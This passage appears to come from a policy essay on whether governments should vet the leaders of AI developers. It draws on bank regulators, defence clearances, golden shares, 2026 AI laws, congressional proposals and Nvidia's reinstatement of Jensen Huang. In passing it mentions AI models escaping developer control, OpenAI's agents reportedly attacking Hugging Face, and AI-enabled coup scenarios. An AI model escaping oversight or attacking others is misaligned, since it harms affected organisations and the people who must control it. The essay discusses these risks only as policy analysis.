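After an appointment, the ECB can still remove a board member who no longer meets the standard, and the British regulators can withdraw an approval or ban someone from the industry. These powers are enforceable because a bank needs a licence to take deposits and could lose it if it kept a leader its regulator had rejected.

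In the US, a bank in financial trouble must notify its regulator before it appoints a director or senior executive. The regulator can object because of the person's competence, experience, character or integrity. Congress passed this law in 1989, after hundreds of savings banks had failed. Regulators do not routinely approve the leaders of healthy banks. A government could similarly require approval of an AI developer's leaders only after a serious accident. This would give officials fewer chances to interfere, but it would not help prevent the first accident.

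### The chair of the Co-operative Bank

In 2010, the FCA's predecessor, the Financial Services Authority, approved Paul Flowers as chair of the UK's Co-operative Bank. Flowers was a Methodist minister and local politician who had worked in a bank only briefly, decades earlier. The regulator knew this and relied on deputy chairs with more financial experience to support him.

Three years later, the bank announced a £1.5 billion capital shortfall, and its parent, the Co-operative Group, lost control of it to investors, including hedge funds. In November 2013, after leaving the bank, Flowers told a parliamentary committee that it had about £3 billion of assets, when the correct figure was £47 billion. The FCA banned him from the industry in 2018 for his personal conduct, not for the bank's losses.

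The case is good evidence that regulatory approval can be a weak check, since the regulator asked about the right weakness and accepted a poor answer. It is weaker evidence that Flowers caused the bank's problems, because many of the bad loans came from its 2009 merger with the Britannia Building Society, before he became chair. A chair who understood banking might have discovered them sooner, but could not have undone the merger.

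An AI regulator would face similar decisions. A candidate who has run a large company may know little about how a model could escape its developer's control, and the developer may answer that capable deputies will advise the candidate. The regulator would have to judge whether the candidate would understand their advice and act on it. It would also need to reconsider its approval if the deputies left.

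### Contracts and golden shares

The US government uses its power as a customer to vet the leaders of some defence contractors. A firm needs a security clearance before it can do classified work, and a foreign-owned firm can get one only by limiting its owner's influence. Under a special security agreement, the owner may put its own representatives on the board, but outside directors must outnumber them. The outside directors are US citizens whom the Defense Department approves. BAE Systems, a British company, runs its American subsidiary under such an agreement.

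A proxy agreement is stricter. The foreign owner gives most of its voting rights to proxy holders, whom the department must also approve, but keeps its claim on the profits. The company can reject either arrangement, but it would lose its classified work.

Clearances also give the government some influence over American-owned firms, because the senior manager responsible for a cleared business must hold a personal clearance. If an AI developer wanted classified work and its chief executive could not get a clearance, it would probably have to do that work in a separate subsidiary run by someone else. The chief executive could still run the rest of the company.

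A government can also get its power from ownership. The Japanese company Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025 after agreeing to give the US government a golden share. The share lets the government appoint one director and veto decisions such as moving the headquarters or closing certain plants. In September 2025, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after the administration threatened to use its veto. A related agreement requires the chief executive and most directors to be US citizens, but neither the share nor the agreement gives the government a vote on each candidate for chief executive.

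China has bought small stakes in units of Chinese internet companies. In 2021, a state-backed investor took 1% of an important Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and named one of the subsidiary's three directors. State investors have taken similar stakes in units of Weibo and Alibaba. ByteDance and Alibaba also develop AI models, but it is unclear how much influence these stakes give the state over that work. The companies need government licences for many of their services, so the state could put pressure on them without owning any shares.

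| Lever | Example | What a company risks by refusing | Could it apply to an AI developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Banks in the UK and euro area | Its permission to operate | Only if a new law required a licence to develop or sell models |
| Contract | Foreign-owned US defence contractors | Classified work | Yes, but only if the developer wanted the contract |
| Ownership | US Steel | The government can enforce rights written into the company's own rules | Only if the owners agreed, or a law or purchase gave the government a share |

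A licence requirement is the strongest of these tools for AI, because it could cover developers that don't want government contracts or investment, but it also gives the government the most power that could be misused.

### What AI law required in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm to the public. One way to comply is to follow a code of practice from July 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter must say who is responsible for managing these risks, who supports and challenges those people, and who oversees the work (for example, a board committee), and must give everyone in these roles enough resources. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

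Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers and order them to restrict or recall a model. It can therefore object if nobody is in charge of safety, but it cannot reject the person the developer chooses.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their internal governance and to report serious incidents. It also bars developers from retaliating against employees who work on serious safety risks and report certain dangers or violations. This gives those employees only limited protection from removal, because the employer can claim to have dismissed them for another reason, as can the employers of Europe's data protection officers.

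New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar rules on safety frameworks and incidents. It creates an AI office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which already assesses the character and fitness of leaders at the banks and insurers it supervises. The Act does not require the department to vet the leaders of AI developers, but the department would have relevant experience if New York ever wanted it to.

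The Illinois legislature passed its own bill, SB 315, in 2026. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the bill differs from others mainly in requiring independent outside audits. An auditor could report that a safety team was weak or that its head lacked authority, but the company would still decide how to respond.

The White House accord of September 2026 also relies on auditors, along with a committee of independent directors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the government does not appoint the auditors and that the accord does not specify a single method of testing. Each company can choose an auditor and directors it is comfortable with. The six companies wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Trump called the approach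 "self-policing".

The accord, the EU's rules, SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not give any authority the power to refuse or remove a developer's leader. Accounts of SB 315 mention no such power. California's separate agreement with OpenAI entitles the attorney general to notice of some major changes, but not to a vote on who leads the company.

### Proposals in Congress

Most recent federal proposals concern models rather than leaders. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government veto a model's release. According to Roll Call (2026), a bipartisan House draft would require large developers to hire an outside organisation to check their safety work twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. The government would license these organisations but would not approve the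 developers' leaders.

Anthropic has drafted a narrower release veto. Its bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also need to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

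The National AI Charter Act is the proposal that comes closest to a check on leaders. Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of the House, published it in October as a framework, and it is not yet a bill. Congress would have to approve the charter of any AI company worth at least $1 billion, and a new federal authority would approve smaller companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Companies would need reapproval every ten years.

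Each board would have to include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. Each company would also need an independent chief safety officer who reported to the board. As Broadband Breakfast describes it, the framework specifies the posts but doesn't give any authority a vote on who fills them. Congress might still refuse a charter because it disliked the chief executive, so the company would have reason to choose someone Congress would accept, at least in the year before its charter expired.

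The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written rules. People who evaded the bill's restrictions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty" (Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). The bill could also ban individuals from the industry for ten years, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. It would therefore let the government remove a leader for breaking the law, but not for incompetence.

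Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January, with Trump still president. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports some bipartisan support for rules on frontier models, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government. Government approval of individual leaders of AI developers is not among the proposals with clear bipartisan support.

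A release veto might still affect appointments. If officials can delay the release of a developer's most profitable model, the developer's board has a reason to choose a chief executive those officials like.

### The return of Nvidia's chief executive

Nvidia is best known for chips, but it also develops AI models and signed the White House accord. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 as the board reportedly prepared to remove him. He had admitted to an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. On 17 November, the board said it did not intend to bring him back, but it reinstated him six days later, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors to do so (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

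WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* quotes Trump as saying, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do." The government had no golden share in Nvidia and no right to approve its leaders, but it did control the export licences the company needs to sell its advanced chips in China. Nobody has shown that Trump threatened to withhold them.

The board had other reasons to change its mind. Nvidia had lost about $1 trillion in market value after Huang's resignation, and current and former employees, investors and Elon Musk had supported his return. The shares rose 31% on the day he came back. As with Sam Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023, it is hard to separate the effect of one powerful outsider from the pressure staff and investors were already applying.

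*Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that senior US officials took part in an assessment before the board voted to reinstate Huang. The assessment resembled a fit-and-proper test, but it had no published criteria. While several congressional investigations were still under way, the administration told Nvidia that it had no national security concerns about Huang's return. Earlier that month, the attorney general had said that the Justice Department had not decided whether the woman was a spy. The officials may have had good evidence, but the public cannot check what standard they applied.

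In August 2025, Trump had already called on Lip-Bu Tan, chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, to resign because of Tan's ties to Chinese companies. Tan kept his job, and about two weeks later Intel agreed to let the government take a stake of roughly 10%. If the demand and the stake were connected, the government used an objection to a leader to get something else, much as Senator Tillis did with his vote.

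Opponents of formal approval can cite these cases to argue that a president who already intervenes this way should not also have a legal veto. Supporters can reply, citing the same cases, that the government already influences who leads technology companies, and that a proper procedure would at least require it to state its reasons.

### The case for approval

The best argument for government approval is that it could work at companies where no other check does. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk can outvote their companies' other shareholders, but they could not overrule a regulator. Directors and shareholders also cannot repeal a law, although they can lobby to change it or move the company.

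Supporters also argue that leading a dangerous business should require proof of competence. Lina Khan, a former Federal Trade Commission chair who endorsed Jayapal's framework, argues that AI companies should have to meet public requirements before they can operate, as banks and nuclear plants do, according to Broadband Breakfast.

Some of the standards for banks would be easy to apply to AI developers because they don't require anyone to predict how dangerous a model will be. One of the ECB's most common concerns is how much time a candidate can give to the job, and EU law generally bars a leader of a large bank from holding executive board posts in two unrelated companies. Musk, who runs both Tesla and SpaceX, would have difficulty meeting that rule. A regulator could also examine a candidate's financial interests, such as Altman's shares in Cerebras, a chip supplier to OpenAI.

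Approval could also clarify who is accountable. Each senior manager at a British bank has a written statement of responsibilities, and regulators can penalise that person for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. If OpenAI had needed such statements, one executive's might have covered the isolation of AI agents during tests, and investigators would have known whom to question first after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Jayapal's framework would similarly require executives to certify their company's safety every quarter under penalty of perjury.

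A public record is a further benefit, though a limited one. Anyone can look up the people the FCA has approved. But when a firm withdraws a doubtful candidate, the public usually never learns the person's name or what was wrong. That candidate could then apply to another company, and only the regulator would know about the first application.

### Loyalty tests, capture and delay

The main objection is that officials could use the test to reward allies and exclude critics, because "integrity" and "judgement" are vague enough to cover a candidate's politics. Even if the regulator never rejects anyone, a chief executive who needs its continued approval may avoid criticising the government or refusing its requests.

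A regulator might instead become too close to the industry. Few people understand frontier models, and many of them work for the developers or hope to. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models, had a budget of only $15 million in 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), which proposed raising it to $100 million. A regulator that depends on companies for expertise may come to share their idea of a good leader. Requiring approvals could also make it harder for new companies to compete, because they would have to pay for the same approvals as large companies with experienced lawyers.

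The regulator's officials could study each candidate closely, but they would have few earlier cases to guide them. Suppose the regulator had to approve the chief executive, chair and head of safety at each of the twelve developers whose policies Stelling and colleagues compared. If each of the 36 posts changed hands every five years, it would assess about seven people a year, compared with the ECB's 1,672. If candidates withdrew after serious concerns at the same rate as at the ECB, one would do so about every eight years.

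Delay is a problem if a company suddenly needs a new leader. OpenAI had three chief executives in five days in November 2023. If the board had needed approval for each of them, even a fast regulator would probably not have finished reviewing the first before Altman returned. A company could prepare by having one or two deputies approved in advance. But the regulator would also have needed to approve Altman's return, and refusing would not have stopped OpenAI's staff from following him to Microsoft.

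Companies could also threaten to move abroad. This would be costly for a large developer, which would have to move its staff and find computing power elsewhere. The US government also controls exports of the most advanced chips. A new company could more easily start in a country with weaker rules. Governments can reduce this risk by applying the test to any company that sells in their market. From January 2027, for example, banks from outside the EU will generally need a physical presence there to take deposits or lend, as the ECB explains. This will give European regulators local managers to assess.

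The same method would work less well for AI. A European regulator could approve the head of OpenAI's office in Dublin, but that person would not decide how OpenAI trains its models in the United States. To influence the choice of chief executive, the EU would have to make access to its market depend on who ran the parent company. The US government would probably see that as interference, and a developer might withdraw some products from Europe instead of changing its leader.

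### Could a government use approval to take control of powerful AI?

A politician could also use the power to approve an AI developer's leaders to gain control of the technology. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could help a small group, including a country's existing leaders, to seize power. Leaders have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. AI systems that could do the same work might obey whoever controlled them. A head of government who could choose the leaders of AI developers might get systems built without safeguards against being used to seize power.

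How easily this could happen depends largely on the fallback, meaning who runs the company if the government refuses a nominee. Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 describes how far a chief executive would go along with a government's demands. The company wants someone at 20. The government wants someone at 80 and abuses its test to refuse anyone it likes less than the fallback. If the old chief executive, at 20, stays after a refusal, the government gains nothing by refusing another person at 20. But if the government can install a temporary administrator at 80, it can refuse everyone except a person at 80, and the company can no longer protect itself by nominating someone else.

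Bank regulators sometimes have this power. In January 2019, after most of the board of the Italian bank Carige resigned, the European Central Bank appointed three temporary administrators to run it. Two of them were already its chair and chief executive, so the bank's leadership changed little. A bank failure can harm depositors within days, which is a reason to let regulators act quickly. At an AI developer, the same power would let officials put a person they chose in charge of systems with military and political uses.

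A law could avoid this by letting the regulator refuse a candidate but never choose one. If it refused, the old leader or a deputy chosen by the board would run the company. But a reckless chief executive could then stay in office while the board proposed a series of unsuitable successors. A separate veto over releases could limit the danger in the meantime.

Even without a veto over appointments, a government determined to control AI could use other methods, such as contracts, export licences and emergency powers. But controlling a company through its leader might attract less attention than seizing it, because the company would still appear private.

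### Limits on the regulator

Supporters of approval suggest several protections, the simplest of which is published criteria. A law could limit the test to matters an outsider can check, such as past dishonesty, relevant experience, conflicts of interest and time available for the job, and forbid questions about politics. The current US approach to reviewing models is not very reassuring. The framework under which the government reviews frontier models was confidential in September 2026, when a coalition letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026) asked Trump to release it.

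Narrow criteria would also make the test less useful. A candidate could be honest, experienced and free of conflicts of interest, and still think the risks from AI are exaggerated. Many people would consider that view the most important fact about the candidate. But if a regulator could refuse someone for their views on AI risk, a later government could use the same rule to refuse someone for worrying too much.

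A right of appeal would help only if the regulator made a formal decision. British candidates and firms can challenge a refusal before an independent tribunal, and banks can ask for a review of an ECB decision or go to the EU's courts. But most firms withdraw a candidate the regulator doubts before it decides, so there is nothing to appeal. They may do this because the regulator is right, or because they do not want to quarrel with an authority that will supervise them for years. The law could require a regulator for AI developers to give the candidate written reasons before the firm withdraws them, and to publish the number of withdrawals each year without naming anyone.

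The Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* made it harder to create an independent licensing body in the United States. Congress could require a bipartisan commission to vet AI leaders, but the president could remove members who refused to approve an ally. The council in Jayapal's framework would be harder to control because it consists of state attorneys general, whom the president cannot dismiss, but it would only advise the new authority.

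States could run their own licensing bodies, since the ruling concerns the president's power over federal officials. New York's Department of Financial Services is an obvious candidate. But a governor could also abuse the licensing power, several states might disagree about the same person, and Congress could override the state laws.

Congress could instead let a federal agency object to a leader but leave the decision to a judge, as Anthropic's draft bill does for dangerous models. Federal judges serve for life, and a president cannot dismiss them for ruling against an ally. The agency would have to present evidence, and the candidate could answer it. A court process would suit a case about past fraud better than a dispute over someone's judgement, and it could take months. A judge also could not remove an unfit leader whom the president wanted to keep, because the agency would not bring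 a case.
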